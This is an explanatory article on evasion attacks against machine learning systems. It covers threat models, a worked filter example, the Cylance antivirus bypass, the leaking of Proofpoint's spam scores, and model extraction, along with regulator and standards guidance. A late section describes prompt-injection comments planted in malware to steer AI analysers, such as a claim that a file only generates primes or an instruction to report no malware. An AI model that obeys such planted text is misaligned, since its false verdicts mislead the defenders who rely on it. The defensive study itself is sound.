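# Weaknesses That Leave Machine Learning Systems Open to Evasion, and the Defences Against Each

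## What evasion is, and the weaknesses that invite it

Evasion is an attack on a machine learning model that is already in use. A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples, called training data. Many such models are classifiers, which sort inputs into classes such as spam and ordinary mail. The attacker alters an input so that the model gives the wrong answer, without changing the model itself. For example, a spammer rewords an advertisement until a mail filter lets it through, or a fraudster wears a wig so that a face recognition service accepts a false driving licence. Researchers call an input altered for this purpose an adversarial example.

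Evasion differs from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data or the model's parameters, usually before the model goes into use. It also differs from privacy attacks, in which the attacker probes a model to learn about its training data or inner workings.

The idea of evasion is older than today's neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces it to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and two 2004 papers on simple spam filters. In 2013 two research groups independently found that an attacker who can inspect a model can use a mathematical search to compute the alteration needed to evade it. One of them showed that deep neural networks for image recognition, which many had thought far more capable than the old filters, fail in the same way. The change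 to the image can be too small for a person to see.

*Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), a report by the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA), defines evasion as a search for small perturbations of the input that cause large changes in the output, and compares the result to an optical illusion for the algorithm. In its example, someone projects an image onto a house, which makes a driverless car brake.

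Attackers outside the laboratory care less about subtlety. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face recognition service that several US states used to check benefit claims, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else. In another of their cases, researchers went through 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the image without using the mathematical search. For evasion to succeed, the altered input must still serve its purpose, so a phishing page must still deceive a visitor and a malicious program must still run.

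### Stating who the attacker is

Whether a model resists evasion depends on what the attacker knows, can change and can observe. Researchers therefore begin by stating these assumptions in a threat model.

Researchers usually limit what the attacker can change with a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed under a stated measure of size. The ℓ∞ measure is the largest change to any single input value, such as the brightness of one pixel. The ℓ2 measure is the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs, and ℓ0 is the number of values changed. A result for one measure and budget is weak evidence about another. A model may withstand a faint change to every pixel but fail when someone puts a few stickers on a road sign, an attack that researchers have carried out.

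In image research, the budget is a proxy for the requirement that a person still recognise the picture. Security software needs other limits, because a program file or a stream of network traffic has to keep working after the change. Vassilev and colleagues note that applying methods from image research directly to such data produces examples that could not exist in practice.

Researchers name attacks mainly by what the attacker knows and observes. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture, its weights (the numbers fixed in training) and its training data. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study white-box attacks to learn how a system performs against the strongest attacker it could face. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also uses knowledge of the defence to design the attack. Researchers have not seriously tested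 a defence if they have tried only ready-made attacks against it.

In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights and can only send inputs and see the outputs. The attack is score-based if the model returns confidence values ("97 per cent spam"), and label-only, or "decision-based" in the terms of Vassilev and colleagues, if it returns only the final answer. Grey-box attacks cover the range between white-box and black-box, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

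An attacker can also develop the attack on a different model, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made to fool one model also fools another. The attacker trains or downloads a surrogate model to stand in for the target, attacks it with white-box methods, and submits the result to the real system. According to several studies, examples transfer because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes.

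### The hundred-feature filter

A small worked example shows why tiny changes can have a large effect. Take a filter that describes each item, an email or a program file, by 100 numbers, its features. Each feature has a weight, which is +0.1 for some features and −0.1 for the others. The filter multiplies every feature by its weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

A positive score means malicious and a negative score means harmless. Suppose typical feature values are about 1 in size and one malicious item scores 0.5, so the filter blocks it.

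An attacker who knows the weights shifts every feature by ε against the sign of its weight. Consider a feature with weight +0.1 that goes from 0.80 to 0.75. It contributed 0.080 to the score and now contributes 0.075. A feature with weight −0.1 that goes from 0.30 to 0.35 contributed −0.030 and now contributes −0.035. In both cases the score drops by 0.005, and a hundred such drops make 0.5. In general:

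change in score = −ε × (100 × 0.1) = −10ε

At ε = 0.05 the score is exactly zero, so a shift just over 0.05 changes the classification. At ε = 0.06 the item scores −0.1 and passes as harmless.

To get the same result from a single feature, the attacker would have to move it by 5, several times its normal size. Spreading the same total over 100 features moves each by only 0.05, or about 5 per cent, which is easy to miss. The filter adds up all the contributions, so the small changes together have the same effect as the large one, provided that they all push in the same direction.

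That proviso separates evasion from ordinary noise. If each feature moves up or down by 0.05 at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically shifts by about 0.05, a tenth of what the attacker needs. With random shifts of 0.051, the verdict would flip only if all 100 went the attacker's way, a chance of less than one in 10³⁰. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns natural changes in a model's data, from robustness to deliberate manipulation. The filter is very robust to random noise but has very little robustness to manipulation, so testing it on noisy data would not warn its owner of the weakness.

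Adding features makes a filter easier to evade. If feature values vary independently around zero, a typical score grows only with the square root of the number of features, because contributions of opposite sign cancel. The attacker's total effect on the score grows in proportion to the number of features. With features about 1 in size and weights of size 0.1, a typical score for 100 features is about 1, and a shift of 0.1 per feature cancels it. Even a modest photograph contains more than 10,000 values, and with that many features a typical score is about 10, which a shift of 0.01 per feature cancels.

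The same arithmetic also gives the defender a guarantee that no change within ε on every feature can lower this filter's score by more than 10ε. With a budget of 0.04, the item's score cannot fall below 0.1, so the filter still blocks it. Researchers call a proven guarantee against all attacks within a budget certified robustness. It is much harder to obtain for large neural networks.

The best shift against the filter depends only on the weights, so a single pattern of changes lowers every item's score by the same amount. The attacker can compute it once and reuse it on any item that scores below 10ε. Something similar holds for neural networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, whose work Vassilev and colleagues describe, constructed single small perturbations that cause misclassification when added to most images and that carry over to networks of different design.

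A network has no fixed weight for each input value, because the effect of each value depends on the others. The attacker instead uses the gradient, which gives how strongly and in which direction a slight change to each value would move the output. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, adapts the attack on the filter to networks. It computes the gradient once and shifts every input value by ε according to the sign of that value's gradient. Because the gradient changes as the input moves, a single step can fail. Projected gradient descent is stronger because it takes many small steps, bringing the result back within the budget after each one.

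### ENISA's list of weaknesses

ENISA compiled its list from more than 200 documents, about half of them on security, and from interviews with an expert group. It ran no experiments. The table below describes in plain words the weaknesses ENISA associates with evasion and lists the controls it offers for each.

| Weakness | Controls that ENISA offers |
|---|---|
| Nothing detects abnormal inputs | Tools that judge whether an input is an adversarial example; a place for the model in the organisation's incident response |
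| The designers gave little thought to evasion | A more resilient model design; security training for everyone involved |
| The model had no training on adversarial attacks | Adversarial examples in the training data |
| The model is widely known, so the attacker can study it | A review of how exposed the model is; a type of model to which attacks transfer less easily; regular security upkeep |
| The attacker controls the inputs completely and can collect input-output pairs | Changes to each input before the model processes it, such as random noise |
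| Too much information about the model is available | Less published information, for example no open-source release |
| The model's outputs give away too much | Shorter outputs, for example the predicted class without its probability |

The original table prints the line on neglect in the design twice. An annex replaces the repeated line with a general failure to consider the attacks an application could face, and the security training belongs with that weakness. ENISA links the last two weaknesses to attackers with white-box or grey-box knowledge.

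Four of the seven weaknesses concern what an attacker can find out. To evade the hundred-feature filter, the attacker needs only the sign of each weight. Publishing the weights reveals these signs immediately. If the model is widely known, the attacker can study it or a surrogate in private. An attacker who can choose inputs freely and see the answers can find the signs by trial and error, faster if the answers include a score.

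Controls on information slow this discovery but do not change the filter, whose score still falls by 10ε for anyone who has the signs. ENISA notes under both of its controls on information that research has shown in many cases that "minimal information is sufficient to mount attacks", and warns in a footnote that an attacker may get around a restricted output by sending more queries. Vassilev and colleagues say that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

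Some of these conditions are also hard to call defects. A mail filter has to accept whatever strangers write, and its users need to know which messages it has blocked. ENISA notes that users and developers sometimes want open-source models, and that adversarial examples may be easier to build for a model whose decisions people can easily understand. The hundred-feature filter is about as explainable as a model can be, so the attacker can work out the evasive shift by hand.

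When an attacker controls the inputs, the defence is to modify them on arrival. If the filter's owner adds random noise of about 0.05 to every feature, the score moves by about 0.05 in either direction. An item that the attacker has brought down to −0.1 would then rise back above zero only about two times in a hundred.

Rounding works better at first. Suppose the owner rounds each feature to the nearest multiple of 0.2, and the original values are already multiples of 0.2. Rounding then removes a shift of 0.06, and the item scores 0.5 again. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can shift features by just over 0.1, which the filter rounds to a full step of 0.2. Each such feature lowers the score by 0.02, so 26 of them are enough. The defence has doubled the change the attacker must make to each feature, but cut the number of features that need changing to about a quarter. This is a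 simple example of an adaptive attack. ENISA also cautions that such modifications should not unduly harm the model's performance on honest inputs, and coarse rounding discards information about those too.

The remaining controls act on the model or add a second check beside it. Training on adversarial examples changes the model's weights and is the most researched remedy on the list. ENISA's "more resilient model design" includes defensive distillation, which trains one network on another's softened probabilities. Its category of reduced outputs includes gradient masking, a family of techniques that deprive the attacker of a useful gradient. Both were doubtful advice by 2021. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner published an attack that defeats defensive distillation, and in 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got past several gradient-masking defences by substituting an approximate gradient for the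 hidden one. Masking the gradient leaves the model's weak directions in place, so the attacker only needs another way to find them.

ENISA concludes that there is "no silver bullet" and that adaptive attackers may bypass some of its controls, though the controls can still make attacks harder. It also notes that there is no standard method for comparing defences and that many of them trade performance for security. Its list is a sound inventory of weaknesses but gives much less guidance on which defences will withstand attacks.

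### Which mitigations have lasted

In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the kind of system, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Evasion falls under predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast) rather than generative AI (systems that write text or make images). It takes place at deployment and violates integrity, which means that the system produces the predictions the attacker wants. The taxonomy has two other kinds of violation: availability breakdown, in which the attack keeps people from using the system, and privacy compromise, in which the system leaks information about the model or its training data. Evasion is listed as NISTAML.022 and black-box evasion as NISTAML.025. The relevant capabilities are control over the input and, for black-box attacks, the ability to send queries.

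Researchers have repeatedly published defences tested only against weak attacks, and others have then broken those defences. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 defences with attacks designed for each one. Later work suggests that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly, which is directly relevant to the first control in ENISA's table.

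Vassilev and colleagues single out three approaches that have proved resilient, each of them costly:

- Adversarial training generates worst-case altered inputs throughout training and teaches the model their correct labels. It makes training expensive and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.
- Randomised smoothing runs the classifier on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent answer. This yields a provable guarantee for changes up to a certain ℓ2 size, though typically only for some of the inputs, and again accuracy suffers.
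- Formal verification proves mathematically that no change within the budget alters the output, as the 10ε bound does for the hundred-feature filter. For neural networks the computation is heavy, scales poorly and supports only certain operations.

The authors consider these the most promising directions, but they still describe building a model that resists evasion without losing accuracy as an open problem. Their reservations apply to the whole field. Common machine learning algorithms lack the formal proofs of security that modern cryptography often rests on, so most defences are used because they appear to work.

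The European standards body ETSI classifies defences by whether they change the model. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024), which concentrates on deep learning, lists data preprocessing, model hardening and robustness evaluation among the mitigations that do, and puts adversarial training in the same group. The mitigations that leave the model unchanged are detecting adversarial examples, restoring the input and restoring the output. Only these are available to an organisation that has bought a finished model and cannot retrain it, though the report's text says the opposite, evidently by mistake. They include several detectors that attackers have broken, so some of the few defences available to such an organisation are among the least reliable. Electronic Specifier's *Mitigation Strategy Report released on securing AI*, published when an earlier edition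 of the report appeared, included the warning that existing mitigations can become less effective as attack techniques develop.

### What the EU AI Act requires

In Europe, protecting some systems against evasion is becoming a legal duty. Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems that achieve and maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 5, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack. These include inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake, which the Act calls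 "adversarial examples or model evasion".

A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. The article now applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety legislation.

Article 15 imposes a broad duty without setting a perturbation budget, naming a threat model or prescribing a particular defence. It requires only that solutions suit the circumstances and the risks, and a summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, which has no legal force, says much the same. ETSI describes its listed mitigations with the same five verbs as the Act, so a provider could cite any of them, including an adversarial example detector, as the kind of measure the Act describes. The provider would still need to test whether the measure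 withstands an adaptive attacker. Paragraph 2 of the article leaves the technical side of measuring robustness to work that the Commission is to promote. Until that work produces agreed methods, two providers could claim an appropriate level of robustness based on tests against very different attackers.

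## Cylance's antivirus, 2019: features an attacker could write

CylancePROTECT was an antivirus product built around a neural network, whereas older products worked mainly from lists of known malicious code. In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, who ran the Sydney security firm Skylight Cyber, published *Cylance, I Kill You!*, a report describing a way to get almost any malicious program past CylancePROTECT. They added text from a computer game to the end of the file without changing the program's own code.

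The result drew attention because of the product's reputation. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), BlackBerry had bought Cylance that year for $1.4 billion, and Cylance claimed its software could detect malicious files two years before they were written.

### How the product scored a file

CylancePROTECT gave each Windows program a score from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most harmless, whereas the hundred-feature filter gives malicious items high scores. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, told Vice that the engine used 4 million features and that the company trained it on about a billion harmless and malicious files. Ashkenazy and Zini found 7,000 features in the version that customers received, and supposed that Cylance had kept only the most useful ones from a longer list.

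To score a file, a parser first took it apart and recorded properties such as its date stamp, sections and text. The product compared each property with reference values stored alongside the network, and raised or lowered some of the 7,000 features according to the result. For example, it checked the date stamp against 3,523 date ranges. Three tables of weights then reduced the 7,000 features to 256 numbers, those to another 256, and those to a single score between −1 and 1, which the log displayed on a scale from −1,000 to 1,000. Each number the tables produced is a weighted sum, like the hundred-feature filter's score, passed through a curved function that lets the network represent more complicated rules.

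Separately from the network, Cylance had stored a few dozen profiles of particular program families. It whitelisted or blacklisted any file close enough to one of them, regardless of the network's score. Ashkenazy and Zini suspected that Cylance had added the profiles in a hurry, to correct the network's mistakes on those programs.

### Finding the text that counted

The two researchers bought a copy of the product and switched on its detailed log, which showed the score of every file. They then wrote a small program that called the product's own scoring code, so they could score any file in private, as often as they liked. The network came with the product as an encrypted file, which they did not need to decrypt at first.

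They first thought of disguising a malicious file as one of the white-listed programs, but dropped the idea because the comparison used thousands of features, some of them extremely hard to change. Adding text was much easier. The product looked up every piece of text in a file in a table stored with the network, and a match changed the features. A program file can carry any amount of text that the program never uses, so anyone can add more without affecting what the program does.

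The table held only hashes of each piece of text, which are short fingerprints that do not reveal the original. Ashkenazy and Zini could see that text mattered, but not which text. They found a clue in the white list, where one profile bore the name of a popular online game. They reasoned that if Cylance had retrained the network to accept that game, the network might now favour anything that resembled it.

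They bought the game, extracted about 5 megabytes of text from its main program and appended it to a slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool. The score rose from −852 to +999. Hashing protected Cylance's table only from people who didn't know what text to look for, so they could hash each piece of the game's text and keep only the pieces whose hashes appeared in the table. This cut the addition to 60 kilobytes without weakening the bypass.

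Nobody outside the company has confirmed their guess about the retraining. Permeh came close to confirming it when he told Vice that, in learning the attributes of good files, it was "entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that".

In the hundred-feature filter, this attack makes a large change to a few features rather than a faint change to every one. Suppose that ten of the features with weight −0.1 measure how much text an item shares with familiar harmless software, and that appending one block of text raises each of them by 0.3. The score then falls by 10 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3. The malicious item from the first section, which scored 0.5, drops to 0.2 and stays blocked. A second copy of the block lowers its score to −0.1, and it passes. The ten text features have now moved by 0.6, more than half their typical size, and the other 90 have not changed. A viewer would notice so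 large a change in a photograph, but nobody reads the unused text in a program file, so the attacker has no reason to keep the change small. The filter's guarantee does not help either, because at ε = 0.6 it allows the score to fall by as much as 6.

### The disputed success rates

Ashkenazy and Zini reported success with all of the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019, as listed by the Center for Internet Security. By appending the text several times, they also succeeded with 340 of a larger set of 384 malicious files, or 88.54 per cent. Vice gave about 84 per cent and SecurityWeek over 83 per cent for the same 384 files. The lower figures probably come from adding the text once, since Vice reported an average score of 0.63 after the change, while Skylight Cyber reported 750 on the scale of a thousand with repeated text.

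In Cylance's internal tests the bypass succeeded 50 per cent of the time, well below the reported rate of approximately 85 per cent. Both figures appear in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), note VU#489481 from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which publishes advisories on software vulnerabilities. The note does not describe Cylance's files or method, so the difference remains unexplained. CERT/CC thought the gap mattered little, since at either rate an attacker would need little effort to find a version that worked. An attacker with a copy of the product can also score each file privately and send out only those that pass. At a 50 per cent rate, half of the available programs would be usable, and the ones sent would seldom fail.

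The company also objected to the word "universal". On the day of publication, it acknowledged an issue that attackers could use to bypass "the anti-malware component of the product", according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*. Three days later, BlackBerry (2019) described a technique that defeated one of several anti-malware components "in certain circumstances", and pointed to the product's other protections, such as its memory defence. Ashkenazy and Zini had already tested this objection by running modified files on virtual machines protected by the product, and nothing blocked them. But by their own figures the product still caught about one file in nine, so "universal" overstated the result.

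### What the design got wrong

The most serious fault was how much weight the network gave to features anyone could add. A feature is attacker-writable if an attacker can set its value without giving up anything the attack needs. Appended text is an extreme case. Other properties are harder to alter. Ashkenazy and Zini cited the number of sections in a program, which takes work specific to each file to change.

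Ordinary training ignores this difference. It gives weight to features that separate the good files from the bad ones in the training data. Text from a popular game does that very well until the weights become known and someone has a reason to paste it into malware. The feature was good evidence about files whose authors were not trying to influence it, but a security product also has to judge files whose authors are.

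One remedy would be to let text count only against a file. If every text feature in the hundred-feature filter could only raise the score, adding text could never make a malicious item look harmless. But Cylance also had to avoid blocking legitimate programs, and games had apparently given it trouble. Evidence that a file is harmless reduces false alarms, but it also helps an attacker who can forge it.

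Shipping the network to every customer made the fault easy to find. The product also had no effective check for tampered files, although it is unusual for a program to suddenly contain a large block of text from an unrelated game. ENISA's list includes counterparts to both weaknesses. Ashkenazy added that the product relied on the network without a second method to check its conclusions. Permeh replied that Cylance also used signatures and fixed rules, but conceded that the AI took precedence, which left the other methods little chance to correct it.

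### Three fixes, and the case for doubting them

BlackBerry announced three changes. One added anti-tampering controls to the parser, intended to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score. BlackBerry did not explain how these controls worked. A simple version would ignore text after the end of the program itself, which would stop an attacker who only appended text but not one who put it elsewhere in the file.

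The company also strengthened the model to detect when certain features become "proportionally overweight". In the hundred-feature filter, this could be a rule that the ten text features can lower a score by at most 0.2 in total. The item that scored 0.5 would then stay at 0.3 or above, however many copies of the text the attacker added, but an item that started at 0.1 would still get through.

Finally, Cylance removed the features most susceptible to tampering. Deleting the ten text features from the filter stops attackers from exploiting them, but the filter loses whatever they contributed on files nobody has tampered with. Ashkenazy told Vice that the bias towards games existed because Cylance had been getting false alarms on them, and that retraining without losing accuracy could not be simple. Permeh thought retraining would not take long.

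By September the company had some outside evidence that the repair worked. It had commissioned SE Labs, a testing firm, to modify common malicious programs using the published technique and others that attackers might plausibly try. BlackBerry reported that the machine learning features of the latest version detected every variation. The company's summary omits the number of files and the additional techniques, so the result is better evidence about the published bypass than about new ones. In the same month Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to verify the fix in the business edition. Skylight nonetheless published the name of the game and the list of text. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, had already called Skylight irresponsible for going public in July without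 first warning Cylance.

CERT/CC accepted that the patch should stop the specific text and make similar bypasses harder to find, but doubted that it would do more. It argued that machine learning commonly relies too much on particular details, and that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It inferred this from the product's resemblance to neural networks that researchers had fooled in face recognition and in the vision systems of self-driving cars. It acknowledged that a program file has to obey strict rules, which might leave an attacker less room than an image does, and that it knew of no public evidence on the point.

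Related evidence came six years later, when Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked Magika, a neural network that Gmail used to identify the type of each attached file and choose a suitable malware scanner. Google had published the network, and the team's tests suggested that Gmail ran the same version. Using gradients to choose which bytes to alter, they made Magika misjudge 90 per cent of malicious files by changing only 13 bytes in each, so that a file could end up with a scanner designed for another type. They then defended the network, assuming that Google could keep a small set of secrets from attackers. Against the defended version, which Google has since put into service, even a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 per cent of the time. Because Magika does not itself detect malware,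 the result does not directly confirm the prediction about Cylance, but it does show that the rules of file formats can leave ample room for evasion.

CERT/CC advised customers to install the patch and to check downloads with other tools, for instance on the mail server or the network. It told developers to keep signatures and fixed rules alongside machine learning, and to test their models with published toolkits for generating adversarial examples. BlackBerry called its models "living models" that need periodic retraining. That fits poorly with a selling point Ashkenazy attributed to Cylance, that a model could be trained once and left alone for a couple of years.

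### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Ashkenazy and Zini had a copy of the network on their own machine, so they could have computed gradients as an academic attacker would. They said they were not AI experts and looked for a shortcut instead. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that attackers outside the laboratory generally do the same. They concluded that much academic research addresses attackers whom companies rarely meet, and that this is why practitioners have not prioritised defences against them.

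For evidence, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no real incident that involved gradients. They also looked at pages that a commercial phishing detector was uncertain about. Most of these differed from anything in its training data, and the few others they examined relied on easy, decades-old tricks like the cropping and blurring described in the first section.

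Their explanation centred on the effort an attack takes. Researchers usually measure the effort of a black-box attack by the number of queries, but in a 2021 anti-phishing evasion contest the winning team used 320 queries and submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker who pays for working time may well prefer the second result. Real systems also surround the model with other checks. Facebook's spam detection had four layers, and the upper ones stopped most attacks. The system also delayed its response, so a spammer could not easily tell what had given a message away.

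The weak point of the argument is that an adversarial example made with gradients may look the same as one made by hand. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged on their conference poster that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)". Their finding has still held up in at least one field, the detection of intruders in network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients there. It adds that outsiders have no access to such a model's gradients and that nobody designs these systems to answer outsiders' queries.

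Those reasons do not hold for antivirus software on a customer's computer. Whoever bought CylancePROTECT in 2019 had the network and could query it without limit. Nasr and colleagues make a similar point about Magika. They say gradient attacks are rare because they are seldom the easiest way to reach the attacker's goal, but with a published network they can be. For Cylance the easiest way was to append text. None of the company's three fixes dealt with the copy of the network that customers had, so even with the easy attack blocked, anyone with enough skill could still use a more laborious one. The argument helps in deciding which attacks to stop first, but it is a much weaker reason to expect that nobody will try the others.

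### Text written for AI analysers

By 2026 many organisations had added large language models to their defences to read and assess suspicious files and emails. Attackers have tried to fool these models with text, much as Ashkenazy and Zini did with Cylance's antivirus. The clearest measurements come from Cisco's security research group, Talos. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), published on 8 October, traces the practice through four malware families and 84 samples collected between January 2025 and July 2026.

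The attack works because a language model asked to analyse a file receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together. If the contents include a sentence that resembles an instruction, a model that does not strictly separate the two may follow it. The earliest family was a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its author added a comment assuring AI tools that they did not need to analyse the file because it only generated prime numbers. The comment did not change what the script did, because computers ignore comments when they run a script. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts by at least four different actors.

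In June 2025 Check Point Research reported malware that, according to the trade publication IT Brew, instructed AI tools to answer that they had detected no malware. Someone in the Netherlands had uploaded the sample to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one such instruction to a named instructor who teaches simulated attacks. It turned up in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use by real attackers. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) describes a script in which a Russia-aligned group that targets Ukraine had left a comment asking for help with making a nuclear weapon. ESET, the security company that found the script, believes the group wanted an AI analyser's safety rules to make it stop reading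 before it reached the malicious part.

There is far less evidence that any of this works. Neither that account nor ESET's comments in it give a success rate. Fetterman reports that the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35 per cent of test runs, and that the effect was inconsistent. A one-in-three chance is still worth having, since the attacker only has to paste in a comment. It does carry a risk, because other programs can search for any text that the model can read. Talos finds its samples partly this way. Such searches work best on wording that attackers copy from one another, as they did with the prime-number comment, and should work less well on new wording.

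The closest parallel to the Cylance bypass is a phishing tactic. In May 2026, IT Brew described emails in which attackers had hidden long stretches of harmless text in a font too small for people to see. One email contained an Adidas newsletter and another an entire romance novel. Luke Wescott of Sublime Security, the email security company that noticed the tactic, had counted a few dozen distinct cases in the week of the interview. "We did not see it work," he said, though he could imagine circumstances in which it would.

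Fetterman recommends building AI analysers so that they always treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. This helps against the prime-number comment and the request for a nuclear weapon, but much less against the romance novel, which contains no instruction. Like the game text in 2019, the novel is false evidence that the message is harmless. How much such evidence should count depends on how easily a sender can supply it.

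## Proofpoint's spam filter, 2019: scores sent out in email headers

Proofpoint Email Protection is a filter that organisations place in front of their mail servers. Unlike Cylance's customers, who had the antivirus network on their own computers, a spammer has no copy of Proofpoint's model and would not normally learn how it scored a message. In 2019 two security consultants found that the product wrote its scores into message headers, and used them to train a copy of the filter.

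Will Pearce and Nick Landers worked at Silent Break Security, a consultancy that simulates attacks on its clients. In *42* (Landers and Pearce, 2019), a talk at the security conference DerbyCon on 7 September, they asked how people who simulate attacks could use machine learning themselves. The notes to the code they released, *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019), describe a tool that attacks Proofpoint's scoring system by "stealing scored datasets" and building a "copy-cat model" from them.

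MITRE added the finding to the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities on 30 March 2020 as *CVE-2019-20634*. The entry covers the product up to 8 September 2019, the day after the talk. Proofpoint later listed all versions as affected and offered changes to settings as the remedy, so that date does not mark a repair.

### From headers to a list of words

Every email carries headers, lines of technical information that mail programs usually hide. Proofpoint's filter added one called X-Proofpoint-Spam-Details, which contained its scoring results. MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI, describes how the two researchers used it. They sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores. Each message had several, so they used simple correlation to find the one that best reflected the filter's overall assessment. They chose "mlxlogscore",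 which was related to the product's spam and phishing scores. It usually lay between 1 and 999, and a higher value meant a safer message, the reverse of the hundred-feature filter's scoring.

They then trained a neural network to predict this score from the text of an email. The network used a bag of words, which records the words in a message but not their order. Next they searched this copy of the filter for the words that moved the score most. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" scored well, while "software", "99" and "unsub" scored badly. They used these findings to write malicious emails that the real filter scored favourably.

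Some of these words make sense, since "unsub" suggests a bulk mailing, but "Tyson" looks like an accident of the data. An attacker can type either one just as easily. As with the game text that fooled Cylance, words that any sender could add improved an email's score.

MITRE concludes that the researchers bypassed the filter, but its account does not give the number of emails or the share that got through. The CVE entry makes the narrower, safer claim that an attacker can craft emails that receive better scores, "with a goal of delivering malicious emails".

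The copy was a surrogate model that the researchers could query in private. Pearce presented the same approach in later slides, *Zen And The Art Of Adversarial ML* (2021). The target's owner sees the attacker collecting data but not searching for weak points.

### How a stranger could read the headers

The scores were meant for the customer's own systems, but senders could also see them in bounce messages, which are notices of failed delivery. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how. A stranger writes to an address that does not exist at an organisation that uses the filter. The filter scores the message, adds the header containing the scores and passes the message to the organisation's mail server. The server finds no such mailbox and sends back a bounce message that includes the header. Each bounce therefore gives the sender the scores for a message whose every word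 they chose.

Proofpoint pointed out that its own product does not create the bounces. The filter annotated messages for its customer's staff, and the mail server returned messages it could not deliver. Both behaviours are ordinary, but together they leaked the scores, which a test of the filter alone would probably have missed.

### Each score is an equation

Model extraction means using a model's answers to rebuild the model or a close copy of it. For a simple model it takes little more than school algebra. Suppose the hundred-feature filter also adds a fixed number b, called the bias, to every score:

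score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀ + b

The attacker chooses the features x and reads the score, so the only unknowns in the equation are the 100 weights and the bias. Each scored input gives one equation, so 101 inputs are enough to find all 101 unknowns, provided that no equation follows from the others. The simplest input has every feature at zero, so its score is the bias, say 0.02. The next has the first feature at 1 and the rest at zero. If it scores 0.12, the first weight is 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.1. Ninety-nine more inputs of this kind give the remaining weights. The attacker can then compute the score of any item without sending it.

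Many models return a probability instead of the raw sum. Logistic regression, a very common classifier, turns a sum z into the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a sum of 0.5 becomes about 62 per cent. The attacker can recover the sum with z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives the same equation as before.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) gave the best-known statement of the attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They showed that d + 1 queries are necessary and sufficient to extract a logistic regression with d features. The attacker can choose all the inputs in advance and send them in one batch. They extracted every such model they trained on public datasets, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. They also attacked models trained in their own accounts on Amazon's machine learning service, where one extraction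 took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost 7 cents.

Neural networks are harder to copy because the equations are no longer linear. The attacker has to search for weights that fit the answers, and may find only an approximate copy. For a small network with 2,225 unknowns, Tramèr and colleagues used 11,125 queries, five for each unknown, and obtained a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) notes that the attacker also has to know how the model is built. An attacker who does not know this can test several guesses against the answers already collected.

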